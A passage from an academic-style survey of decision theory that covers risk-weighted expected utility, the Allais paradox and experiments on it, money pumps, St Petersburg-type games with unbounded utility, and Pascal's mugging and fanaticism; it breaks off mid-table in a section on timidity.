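The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, which is guaranteed, and adds each successive increase in utility, weighted by r(q), where q is the probability of doing at least that well. The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(q) = q, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(q) = q², the agent is cautious, because an improvement with a probability of one half gets a weight of only a quarter. The coffee drinker who enjoys both cups equally would then value the coin toss at ¼ × 2 = 0.5 cups and prefer the sure cup.

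Here are the Allais lotteries with r(q) = q² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, one million and five million:

| Lottery | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.09 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.1² × 2 = 0.0200 |

An agent who squares probabilities therefore chooses A and D, as many people do. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities chooses B and D.

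The theory also avoids Rabin's result. Suppose someone squares probabilities and values every dollar equally. They value an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at −100 + ¼ × 210 = −$47.50, so they refuse it however rich they are. But they accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount above $3,000.

Buchak's agents still obey a restricted form of the sure-thing principle, which applies only when the tickets have the same order, from worst prize to best, in all the lotteries compared. It doesn't cover the Allais choices, because tickets 12 to 100 pay more than ticket 1 in B and less than ticket 1 in C. Changing the prize on those tickets therefore changes which tickets count as the bad cases. Allais instead proposed adding a term to a gamble's expected utility for the spread of its results.

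Buchak argues that an agent's probabilities and utilities don't settle how much a chance of doing very well can make up for a chance of doing badly. Her encyclopedia entry compares the risk function to a view about how to share benefits among one's possible future selves. The comparison is helpful but also suggests an objection. A society that accepts a smaller total benefit to help its worst-off members is helping people who exist. Only one of a person's possible future selves will ever exist, so it is less clear why the unlucky one should get extra weight.

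### Choosing in stages

When choices come one after another, an agent who squares probabilities can prefer to turn down free information. Suppose someone draws the ticket and offers to say whether it is one of the first eleven before the agent chooses between A and B. If it is not, both lotteries pay a million. If it is, the agent must choose between a sure million and ten chances in eleven of five million. The gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65, against 1 for the million, so the agent will take it. Hearing the announcement therefore amounts to choosing B, which the agent ranks below A, so the agent would rather not be told.

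In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free information before deciding.

An exploiter can also make money from the agent, using the pump for independence in *Money-Pump Arguments*. The agent starts with A, and the exploiter asks for $1,000 to go away. If the agent refuses and the ticket is one of the first eleven, the exploiter will offer to swap the agent's million for the ten-in-eleven gamble. The agent foresees accepting that swap, so refusing to pay amounts to holding B. The agent prefers $999,000 to B, so it pays. It could have kept the whole million by turning down both offers.

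Not everyone who gives the common Allais answers would take the gamble after hearing that the ticket was one of the first eleven. Gustafsson has another pump that works whether or not they would. The agent gets C if a fair coin lands heads and B if it lands tails. After the toss, the agent will pay a dollar to swap C for D, or a dollar to swap B for A. But an even chance of B or C gives the same overall chances as an even chance of A or D: 5% for five million, 50% for one million and 45% for nothing. The agent therefore pays a dollar however the coin lands, without improving those chances. An agent who foresees this will pay a smaller fee at the start to avoid the later offers, although refusing every offer would have cost nothing.

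The economist Peter Hammond gave a more general argument in 1988. He assumed that at each point agents consider only the results they can still reach, and that they carry out the same plan whether they choose all at once or step by step. He proved that nobody who violates independence can always satisfy both conditions.

Defenders of theories like Buchak's reply in two ways. Some accept the drawbacks but deny that they show irrationality. Buchak has defended refusing free information because it can mislead. That happens here if the ticket is number 1, since the announcement leads the agent to give up a million and get nothing. The danger is real, but the announcement is true, and the agent is protecting themselves from their own response to it, which is odd if that response would be reasonable.

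The other reply is that the agent can plan to keep A whatever they hear, and then do so, which leaves the exploiter with nothing. This means rejecting separability, the assumption that only what an agent can still reach matters. Gustafsson defends the assumption, but it is very close to the point in dispute. Independence implies that results on tickets 12 to 100 shouldn't affect a choice that concerns the other eleven, and separability implies the same once the announcement has ruled those tickets out. Someone who doubts independence therefore has some reason to doubt separability, so the pump is unlikely to persuade them. It does show that they can't give up independence without changing some of their other views about choice.

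### Many gambles taken together

Johanna Thoma raised a different problem in 2019. Agents like Buchak's are very cautious about a single gamble, but much less cautious when they treat it as one of a long series.

If a gamble has probability q of paying at least some amount, then q² is the probability that two independent plays both pay at least that much. An agent who squares these probabilities therefore values a gamble at the average result of the worse of two plays. Samuelson's toss wins $200 or loses $100. If the agent values every dollar equally, one toss is worth −$25, so the agent refuses it. But 100 tosses together are worth about $4,150, not far below their expected value of $5,000. For 10,000 tosses, the value per toss is about $49, against an expected value of $50.

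People face many gambles in their lives, and an agent who considers them together should usually behave almost like someone who maximises expected value. Such an agent has little reason to refuse a favourable $100 bet, so the theory loses much of its advantage over expected utility in Rabin's example. An agent who considers each bet separately can keep refusing, but the resulting series of choices is much worse by their own standards. The argument is weaker for decisions about a career or a serious operation, because people face too few comparable gambles for the risks to even out.

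Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg also questioned in 2017 whether the theory explains the Allais choices. A million dollars is not a final outcome, because how well the winner's life goes still depends on other things, such as health and marriage. Suppose these add an independent, bell-shaped variation to the agent's utility, with a standard deviation of a tenth of the utility of a million. Then even A's outcome is uncertain. The agent who squares probabilities now values A at 0.944 and B at 0.945, and so chooses B. A more cautious risk function could restore the preference for A, but the example shows how much the explanation depends on treating the million as a final outcome.

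### How common are the Allais answers?

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox a fragile finding. In each experiment, people made both choices. Choosing A and C, or B and D, was consistent with expected utility. Choosing A and D was the Allais pattern, and choosing B and C was its reverse.

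The Allais pattern was about three times as common as its reverse when the prizes were hypothetical, but slightly less common than its reverse when they were real. How the options were presented also mattered. John Conlisk gave 236 people a choice with hypothetical prizes in the millions, and 44% showed the Allais pattern while 7% showed the reverse. When he broke the same chances into steps for 212 other people, 11% showed the Allais pattern and 17% the reverse. Across all the experiments, Blavatskyy and colleagues estimated that showing each option as a single list of prizes and probabilities made the Allais pattern 13.5 percentage points more likely.

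The reverse pattern tends to appear when the risky option in the first choice adds about equal chances of getting nothing and of getting the top prize. In one such test with real prizes, 56% of 155 people showed the reverse pattern and 3% the Allais pattern. Neither expected utility nor squaring probabilities can produce the reverse pattern, so these results count against both theories as descriptions of behaviour. Nobody has tested the choices with real payments of millions, the stakes at which certainty seems to matter most.

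Economists still disagree about whether people systematically show a related pattern, the common ratio effect. Some people prefer a sure $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. This also violates independence, since the second pair only multiplies both chances by two thirds. Squaring can't produce the effect, but averaging q and q² can. McGranaghan, Nielsen, O'Donoghue and others objected that random errors in people's choices can bias the usual tests. They asked people to value the lotteries instead, and found no systematic effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, argue that the valuation method is itself biased. They applied a stricter test of paired choices to existing data and found that the effect was still very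 common.

### Do people correct themselves?

Counting violations doesn't show whether people would stand by them. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested this with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. The subjects first saw general rules about lotteries, illustrated with coloured circles, and decided whether to let each rule determine a choice for them. Six of the rules were standard axioms and six were their opposites, included to detect people who would agree to anything. Independence was selected by 83% of them, and its opposite by only 14%. The subjects then chose between actual lotteries with prizes of up to $30, and 75% of those who had selected independence violated it at least once.

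Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed the subjects each conflict between a rule they had selected and their own choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing, and any of these decisions could affect their pay. The results for violations of a selected rule were:

| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
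| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Opposite of independence | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |

In the remaining cases, the subjects made some other change. Across the axioms as a whole, people who resolved a conflict usually did so in the axiom's favour. The evidence for independence is much weaker. Nearly half of the conflicts remained, and people also changed some of their choices to fit the opposite rule, which hardly anyone would defend. In an online version with 500 participants, people changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of violations, and the figure for its opposite was also 31%.

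Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time. People were clearly more likely to revise their choices to fit an axiom than to fit its opposite for only two axioms, and independence was not one of them. The two were transitivity and the rule that someone who picks an option from three should still pick it when one of the others is removed. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise violations of complicated axioms even when someone points them out. They also cite recent experiments by Humphrey and Kruse, in which people kept violating independence after reading Savage's arguments for it.

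The answer also depends on how experimenters ask the question. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, showed people choices that were inconsistent with expected utility and let them reconsider. When participants saw a gamble both as one step and as several, they tended to revise their answers towards independence. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, removed the implausible opposite rules, which they thought made the axioms look better by comparison. They let everyone revise, including people who had rejected an axiom at the start, and used lotteries in which avoiding regret might be a reason to break one. One of their four axioms was branch independence, the one that the Allais choices violate most directly. Of the violations they could classify, about 70% were intentional, meaning that people kept their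 choices and did not endorse the axiom at the end. Because the lotteries were chosen as likely to give people a reason to break the axioms, that figure is not an estimate of how often violations are intentional in general.

Savage defended independence by appealing to what readers would do once they noticed the conflict, which experiments can test. If nearly everyone changed their choices as Savage did, it would be reasonable to treat the Allais answers as a slip, like a mistake in addition. In the experiments so far, though, many people who prefer A and D keep those preferences after seeing the argument against them. A defender of independence therefore has to show what is wrong with wanting certainty, and can't assume that these people failed to notice the conflict. No experimental result can settle whether rationality requires independence, since most people could be wrong about it even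 after reflection.

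## Does the average still make sense when utilities have no limit?

A lottery with finitely many outcomes always has a finite expected utility, but if a lottery has infinitely many outcomes, its expected utility can be infinite or fail to exist.

The oldest example is the St Petersburg game. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The first head comes on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ and pays 2ⁿ dollars, so each possible length of the game adds one dollar to the expected payout:

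½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

A player who maximizes expected value should therefore pay any finite price to play once. Yet half of all players win only $2, and three quarters win no more than $4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* quotes the philosopher Ian Hacking, who thought that few people would pay even $25 to play.

Daniel Bernoulli's cousin Nicolaus posed an early version of the problem, with a die, in a letter of 1713. In 1728 the mathematician Gabriel Cramér simplified it by replacing the die with a coin, and suggested that the usefulness of a sum of money might grow with the square root of the sum. On that assumption, the game is worth about 2.9 coins if the prizes are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

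### Faster-growing prizes

Bernoulli's logarithm also gives a finite price. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025) sets out the sum for prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on, ignoring whatever the player already owns:

½ ln 2 + ¼ ln 4 + ⅛ ln 8 + … = 2 ln 2 = ln 4

The game is then exactly as good as a sure $4. If existing wealth is counted, a player with $1,000 would pay at most about $11 to play, and a millionaire about $21.

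In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger showed that the logarithm gives a finite answer only because these prizes grow slowly enough. In Menger's game, a first head on toss n multiplies the player's wealth by e^(2ⁿ), which is about 7 on the first toss, 55 on the second, 2,981 on the third and 8.9 million on the fourth. The logarithm of wealth rises by 2, 4, 8 and 16 while the probability halves with each toss, so the expected gain in utility is once again 1 + 1 + 1 + .... *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) adds that even a tiny fraction of such a lottery should be better than any fixed sum. Cutting every prize to a millionth subtracts only 13.8 from each logarithm, so the expected utility is still infinite.

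The same method works against any utility curve with no upper limit, because for each n there is some prize with a utility of at least 2ⁿ. Peters (2011) objects that Menger left out the ticket price. Under Bernoulli's formula, the loss of utility from buying a ticket grows without limit as the price approaches the player's whole fortune, so the player should not pay that much. The correction is fair, but someone offered Menger's game for free should still prefer it to any sure sum.

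Modern versions therefore state the prizes directly in utility, with 2ⁿ units for a first head on toss n. Flattening the utility curve for money can't help, because these numbers already account for how much less each extra dollar is worth. The prizes also don't have to be money. A commenter on *Utilitarianism is irrational or self-undermining* suggests a life that lasts 2ⁿ years with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is certain to end but has an infinite expected length.

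### Better than every prize it can pay

If the organisers stop the game after n tosses and pay nothing when no head has appeared, the shortened game has an expected utility of n. The full game pays at least as much in every case and more in some, so it is better than the shortened game for every n, and therefore better than any finite prize. But every prize in the game is finite, so whatever the player wins, they would have preferred to keep the ticket unplayed.

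Giving the ticket an infinite price doesn't help. Russell and Isaacs (2020) point out in *Infinite Prospects* that anything better than every finite sum, as true love might be, is also better than the ticket, because the ticket is certain to pay only a finite sum. The ticket is itself better than every finite sum, so no sure thing is worth exactly as much.

Games that are plainly different can also have the same infinite expectation. The Petrograd game pays a dollar more than the St Petersburg game however the coin lands. Its expectation is infinity plus one, which is still infinity, so a player who compares expectations should be indifferent between the two games. That player should also be indifferent between a St Petersburg ticket and a coin toss to win one.

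In 2004 the philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek described a game that has no expectation, finite or infinite. In their Pasadena game, if a coin first lands heads on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n dollars when n is odd and loses that amount when n is even. The Altadena game pays one dollar more in every case.

| First head on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 |
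| Pasadena payoff | $2 | −$2 | $2.67 | −$4 | $6.40 |
| Payoff × probability | 1 | −1/2 | 1/3 | −1/4 | 1/5 |
| Altadena payoff | $3 | −$1 | $3.67 | −$3 | $7.40 |

Adding the products in the order of the tosses gives the alternating harmonic series, 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …, which sums to the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. Adding the same terms in a different order, with two losses after each gain, gives half that total.

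Rearranging the terms can give any total. To reach 100, we add gains until the total passes 100, then losses until it falls below 100, then gains again, and so on. We can always cross 100 again because the gains alone add up to infinity, and so do the losses. The terms also shrink towards zero, so the total settles on 100.

Nothing requires us to add the terms in the order of the tosses, because a lottery is only a list of outcomes with their probabilities. A casino could run the same lottery with one spin of a wheel, where no result comes before another. The Pasadena game therefore has no expectation, and neither does the Altadena game. The rule can't rank them, although Altadena is clearly better.

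### Why the axioms limit utility

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, as the online post *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out. Someone who values every additional dollar equally, without limit, can satisfy all four axioms over these lotteries, but not if the axioms also apply to lotteries with infinitely many outcomes.

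Suppose utility has no upper limit. We give some outcome z a utility of 0 and choose outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on. Let S be the lottery that gives xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ. Let Sₙ be the same lottery with z in place of every prize after the nth. The expected utility of Sₙ is then at least n.

Wherever S and Sₙ differ, S gives the better outcome, so S is better than Sₙ for every n. It is therefore better than x₁, which is better than z. By continuity, the agent must be indifferent between x₁ and some mixture that gives S with probability p and otherwise z. This p can't be zero, because x₁ is better than z. But if p is above zero, independence implies that the mixture is better than one that gives Sₙ with probability p and otherwise z. The expected utility of that second mixture is at least p × n, which is greater than the utility of x₁ when n is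 large enough. So the first mixture is better than x₁ for every p above zero, and continuity fails. A similar proof with losses shows that utility needs a lower limit too.

Savage's axioms also imply that utilities have a limit, which Savage did not foresee. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, recounts that Savage and Peter Fishburn discovered this, and that Savage noted it in the second edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*. The economist Kenneth Arrow, who found the same result for similar axioms, accepted the limit in order to avoid the St Petersburg paradox.

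Wakker instead blames completeness, because Savage requires the agent to rank every possible act, including those with infinite expectations. In Wakker's version, the agent must rank acts with finitely many outcomes but may leave unranked any act whose expected utility isn't finite. A further condition ensures that cutting off an act's most extreme prizes makes as little difference as one likes, if the cut is far enough out. Utility can then be unlimited, and the theory still covers bell curves, which have no largest value but have a finite average. However, it doesn't determine how to rank the St Petersburg game.

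### Clashes that don't involve continuity

The argument that people who violate an axiom can be exploited is weakest for continuity, so one might give that axiom up. But unlimited utilities also conflict with other principles.

Russell and Isaacs illustrate one conflict with the example of Lin, who values every dollar equally and holds a ticket for a St Petersburg game, A. Someone in Long Beach offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate St Petersburg game, B, and to add $100. The round trip costs $50, so Lin goes. On the doorstep she learns that B has paid $16. Her unplayed ticket is worth more to her than the $116 she would now get for it, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever finite sum B had paid.

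Russell and Isaacs trace the loss to a principle that Lin violates. Savage's sure-thing principle implies that if a question has finitely many possible answers, and one option is better than another given each answer, then that option is better overall. The countable sure-thing principle extends this to questions with countably infinitely many answers. Given any result of game B, Lin prefers A, and given any result of game A, she prefers B. The countable principle would therefore require her to prefer each game to the other.

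The same conflict arises for lotteries if independence applies to mixtures of infinitely many parts. S is a mixture of its prizes and also, in the same proportions, a mixture of infinitely many copies of itself. Since S is better than each of its prizes, this extended independence implies that S is better than itself.

Russell and Isaacs argue that anyone who accepts the usual arguments for Savage's principle, from money pumps and the value of free information, should also accept the extension. This is persuasive, because a question with infinitely many possible answers, such as how many tosses a game took, is no stranger than one with two. But it won't persuade those who, like Buchak, reject Savage's finite principle too.

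The extended principle does not quite require utility to be bounded. Someone can obey it and still prefer any chance of a trip to the aquarium, however small, to a certain trip to the park. But it rules out an endless series of prizes in which each is at least twice as good as the one before. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, proved that the preferences that satisfy the principle are those we can represent with sequences of bounded utilities, compared like words in a dictionary, so that later utilities matter only if the earlier ones tie.

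Russell and Isaacs say they don't know whether to accept this conclusion. Their doubts come partly from the example of Methuselah, who would give up a dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if it offered enough extra years. His attitude seems perfectly sensible. But unless some finite lifespan is infinitely better to him than a dollar, it commits him to preferring some St Petersburg lottery, with lifespans as prizes, to every lifespan the lottery could give him.

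In 2009 the statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that unlimited utilities conflict with another pair of principles. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, gives a version about numbers of happy lives, which works equally well for a player who values every dollar the same. Let W be the St Petersburg game and w the amount it pays. The organisers also toss one extra coin, which decides how games X and Y pay:

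| Extra coin | W | X | Y | X and Y together | Double W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | w | 1 | 2w − 1 | 2w | 2w |
| Tails | w | 2w − 1 | 1 | 2w | 2w |

X and Y each pay $1 with probability ½, $3 with probability ¼, $7 with probability ⅛ and so on. Each is like the St Petersburg game with every prize reduced by $1.

The principle of stochastic dominance ranks one lottery above another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of success, and a better chance of reaching some level. By this principle, W is better than X and better than Y. By separability, the other principle, adding the same extra gamble to two options doesn't change which is better. W is better than X, so double W is better than X and W together. W is also better than Y, so X and W together are better than X and Y together. Double W is therefore better than X and Y together, although the two options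 pay exactly the same in every case.

Seidenfeld and his colleagues concluded that two lotteries can differ in value even if they give the same prizes with the same probabilities. Russell finds this hard to accept, because it would then matter which coins the organisers used, and he thinks separability is more likely to be the false assumption. Giving up separability isn't such a loss for money, since someone whose utility isn't linear in money has good reason to care how one gamble pays off alongside another, as people who buy insurance do. Giving it up is stranger for lives, because the value of saving people here could then depend on a lottery in a distant galaxy.

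### Four ways out

With bounded utility, every lottery has a finite expectation, and the agent can keep completeness, continuity, stochastic dominance and the countable sure-thing principle. In Cramér's version, ten million coins satisfy every reasonable desire, so more coins add nothing. A bounded curve can also keep rising by ever smaller amounts. Either way, nobody can build a St Petersburg game with prizes in utility, because the utilities can't keep doubling. But the agent can no longer value each extra dollar, year or life equally, which also affects some finite gambles.

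Mark Colyvan proposed comparing acts by their differences in utility instead. For each state, the agent subtracts one act's utility from the other's, multiplies the difference by the state's probability, and adds up the results. Petrograd pays one dollar more than St Petersburg in every state, so its expected advantage is one dollar, and Altadena has the same advantage over Pasadena. The method ranks acts the same way as expected utility when there are finitely many states. It also keeps separability, since a gamble added to both acts cancels out.

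But Colyvan's method can't also satisfy stochastic dominance, and it can't rank W against X in the table above. W pays w − 1 more when the extra coin lands heads and w − 1 less when it lands tails, and the method can't compare the two lotteries because the expected advantage and the expected disadvantage are both infinite. Christopher Meacham's variant, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, arranges each lottery from its worst outcome to its best before subtracting. W then beats X by a dollar, but the variant can't satisfy separability.

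Such methods leave some pairs of lotteries unranked, and these gaps are hard to fill. Russell reports that Luc Lauwers proved that when utilities are unlimited, nobody can explicitly construct a complete ranking that obeys a principle like independence. Such rankings can be shown to exist only by using the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory.

Kenny Easwaran's proposal gives the Pasadena game a value of its own. A lottery has a weak expectation if, as the number of plays grows, the probability that the average payoff is close to some fixed number approaches one. The average need not settle permanently near that number in any single endless run. The Pasadena game has a weak expectation of about $0.69, and the Altadena game a dollar more. The St Petersburg game still has no finite value, because its average payoff tends to keep growing. Easwaran's method also relies on long-run averages,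 so it faces the old difficulty of explaining why those averages should guide someone who will play only once.

The remaining approach is to allow infinite utilities but distinguish between them. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) uses hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers with infinite and infinitely small ones. Each hyperreal is defined by an endless sequence of ordinary numbers. One hyperreal is larger than another if its sequence is ahead in all but finitely many places, and a further rule decides cases in which neither sequence stays ahead. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … defines an infinite number called ω. Adding up the St Petersburg game's expected utility toss by toss gives running totals of 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the game is worth ω. A coin toss for a ticket to the game is then worth ω/2, so a player no longer has to be indifferent between the coin toss and the ticket itself.

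Ord adds the terms in a different order, going through every whole-number prize from 1 upwards. The running totals are then 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and so on, which define a much smaller infinite number, roughly the base-2 logarithm of ω. So the answer depends on the order of addition, as in the Pasadena game. Some other sums depend on the rule for undecided cases, which nobody can specify completely. We also have to give up ordinary continuity, though we may be able to keep a version that allows infinitely small probabilities.

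Ord also accepts that giving the St Petersburg game an infinite value leads to guaranteed regret, because someone who gave up a sure outcome of that value for a ticket would end up with a finite prize. His best guess is that we should abandon the principle that a lottery can't be worth more than every one of its possible outcomes. His method shows that we can calculate with infinite expectations, which weakens the case for bounding utility merely to avoid them. The method does not help Lin, who loses $50 because of her preferences, whatever numbers we use to describe them.

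Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, prove a more general result without assuming bounded utility or continuity. They call preferences coherent, roughly, if no finite set of exchanges the agent would accept adds up to a clear loss. Any complete and coherent ranking of a suitable range of gambles matches their expected values in some number system that extends the ordinary one. In that system, the value of two gambles held together is the sum of their separate values. In the table, X and Y together pay twice as much as W, so they can't each be worth a dollar less than W. An agent with such a ranking must therefore value some games differently even though they offer the same prizes with the same chances.

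### When resources are finite

No real bank could pay every St Petersburg prize. If the bank has 2ᵐ dollars and pays out all of it whenever the prize is larger, the game's expected payout is m + 1 dollars. That is $31 for a bank with about a billion dollars, and only $51 for one with more than a quadrillion. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey concluded that anyone who offers the full game is lying. Hájek and Michael Smithson replied that if the player gives the offer any chance of being genuine, the expected utility is still infinite. The bank's limit therefore resolves the paradox only for someone who is certain of it, or who may ignore a tiny chance of an enormous gain.

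Someone choosing an insurance policy or an investment can usually list finitely many outcomes, or use a distribution with a finite average. Colyvan's, Easwaran's and Ord's methods then rank the options as ordinary expected utility does, apart from infinitely small differences in Ord's case. Of the four approaches, only bounded utility can change the advice, because it restricts the utilities used in the calculation.

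Uncertainty about a rate can produce an infinite expectation, even in practical planning. Ord gives the example of a future that faces a constant but unknown risk of ending. If the risk is r a year, the future lasts 1/r years on average, which is finite for any r above zero. But if a planner thinks every rate between 0 and 1% is equally likely, the expected duration is infinite, because 1/r grows so quickly as r approaches zero. A planner who values each year equally then can't rank policies by their expected utilities if all of them leave this uncertainty in place. Colyvan's method may still rank them if the expected difference between them is finite.

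The planner could also assume a lowest possible rate. With a minimum of one in a million a year, the expected duration is about 920 years, and with one in a trillion it is about 2,300. Assuming the lower minimum more than doubles the planner's estimate of the future's value, and the planner is unlikely to have evidence for choosing between the two.

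## Should a tiny chance of an enormous gain decide a choice?

A gamble can cause trouble for the rule even if it has only two possible results, both finite. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky described one he called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill a number of people too large to write out in ordinary notation if he doesn't get it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a version in 2009 in which the mugger has forgotten his weapon and offers a reward instead. He asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with a vast number of extra happy days.

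Suppose the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and he thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the mugger will keep the promise. If he values every happy day equally, a promise of two quadrillion happy days has an expected utility of two days, so under the rule he should hand over the wallet. If he thinks the chance is even smaller, the mugger can make up for it by promising more days.

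Philosophers call the general thesis fanaticism. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defines it as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V such that a lottery giving V with probability ε, and otherwise zero, is better than v for certain. The zero is only a point on the scale, so it can stand for a terrible outcome. Fanaticism can therefore require people to give up a guaranteed utopia for a gamble that has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of something even better and otherwise ends all life on Earth.

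Whether expected utility leads to fanaticism depends on whether utility has an upper limit. If the "otherwise" outcome has a utility of 0, the gamble is better than the sure thing when ε × U(V) > U(v), or equivalently when U(V) > U(v)/ε. Some prize is always good enough if utility has no upper limit, but if utility can never exceed M, no prize is good enough once ε is smaller than U(v)/M. The axioms allow utility with or without an upper limit, as long as they cover only lotteries with finitely many outcomes.

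Most recent writers discuss fanaticism as a question in ethics. A person might tire of extra years, but the millionth life saved seems to matter as much as the first. In Wilkinson's main example, a donor with $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or pay for research that has a tiny chance of making an immense number of blissful lives possible in the far future.

### Are bigger promises less believable?

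Pascal could reply that he should lower his probability that the mugger will keep the promise at least as fast as the mugger raises the offer. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for doing this in Yudkowsky's version. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of N people, so anyone should think it roughly 1/N likely that they are. His reason doesn't obviously apply to Bostrom's version, where the prize is more days of life for Pascal himself.

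If the probability of receiving N days is c/N for some constant c, the expected gain is c days however many the mugger promises. But suppose Pascal thinks he might receive 2 days, or 4, or 8, and so on, and gives each number N a probability of c/N. Each possibility then adds c days to the expected total, which is infinite, as in the St Petersburg game. For the total to be finite, the probabilities must fall faster than the prizes grow.

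The laws of probability don't guarantee that the probabilities of larger prizes shrink fast enough to offset the prizes' growth. The probabilities of ever larger prizes must shrink towards zero, because their total can't exceed one, but the prizes can grow faster than the probabilities shrink. Giving less probability to more complicated hypotheses doesn't guarantee it either. A short phrase can describe an enormous number, so a promised prize can become vastly larger while the hypothesis hardly becomes more complicated.

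Experience gives only weak guidance on how fast the chance of success falls as the possible gain grows. The philosopher Christian Tarsney asks how much harder it is to save 100 million lives than to save 100. The larger project saves a million times as many lives, so it has the lower expected value if it is 10 million times harder, but the higher one if it is only 100,000 times harder. Some people credit the plant scientist Norman Borlaug with saving more than a billion people from starvation, and studies of public health programmes usually find a few that are vastly more cost-effective than the typical one. These examples suggest that the chance of success doesn't always fall as fast as the possible gain grows.

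Pascal may still have good reason to distrust a mugger who keeps raising the offer. But fanaticism also covers gambles whose odds are known, and distrust of muggers is no reason to ignore a tiny chance in those. For example, a fair coin lands heads fifty times in a row about once in a quadrillion attempts, however large the prize.

### Fifty thousand good trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers a hundred years at a slightly lower probability, and so on.

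| Trades made | Years of happy life | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only a tenth of a percent, so each looks worth making. But after 50,000 trades, the person has given up a guaranteed year of happy life and will almost certainly die that night.

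Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of such gambles has one of three unwelcome features. A reckless theory implies that, for any sure payoff, an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize is better, which is essentially fanaticism. A timid theory implies that in some cases no increase in a prize, however large, can make up for a tiny fall in its probability. On the remaining theories, betterness is not transitive. Suppose a theory isn't timid but betterness is transitive. Starting from any sure payoff, we can repeatedly lower the probability slightly and raise the prize enough to make each gamble better than the last, until the probability is as small as we like. By transitivity, the final gamble is better than the original payoff, so the theory is reckless.

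An agent with bounded utility has transitive preferences and isn't reckless, so it must be timid. Suppose an agent's utility for x extra years is x/(x + 100), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. The agent makes the first five trades and then has a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years. The utility of those years is more than 99.9% of that limit, so no number of extra years can make up for lowering the probability by another tenth of a percent.

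Timidity has stranger results than stopping after five trades, which may sound sensible. Suppose ten billion happy years is close to the upper limit of someone's utility. One coin toss gives them ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. They can prefer the first toss because of the extra second of misery in the second, although the chance of the reward is one half in both.

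The philosophers Bottomley and Williamson, who also try to avoid fanaticism, point out that its opponents can deny that every such trade is worth making. That position is consistent, but we can't reject fanaticism just because it is counterintuitive, since the alternatives are too. Wilkinson also doubts our intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

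Recklessness has another drawback if infinite rewards are possible. For any sure finite payoff, a reckless agent already prefers a tiny chance of some larger finite prize. An infinite prize is better than that finite one, so by transitivity the agent must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good for certain.

### Distant galaxies and ancient Egypt

Beckstead and Thomas also object that timidity makes choices depend on things the agent can't affect. The same utility function, applied this time to the number of happy lives, shows how. Someone draws one of 1,000 tickets, which also settles how many people live in a galaxy nobody here can reach:

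| | Tickets 1–999 | Ticket 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Distant galaxy | 100,000 lives | none |
| Act A adds | a trillion lives | none |
| Act B adds | none | 100,000 lives |

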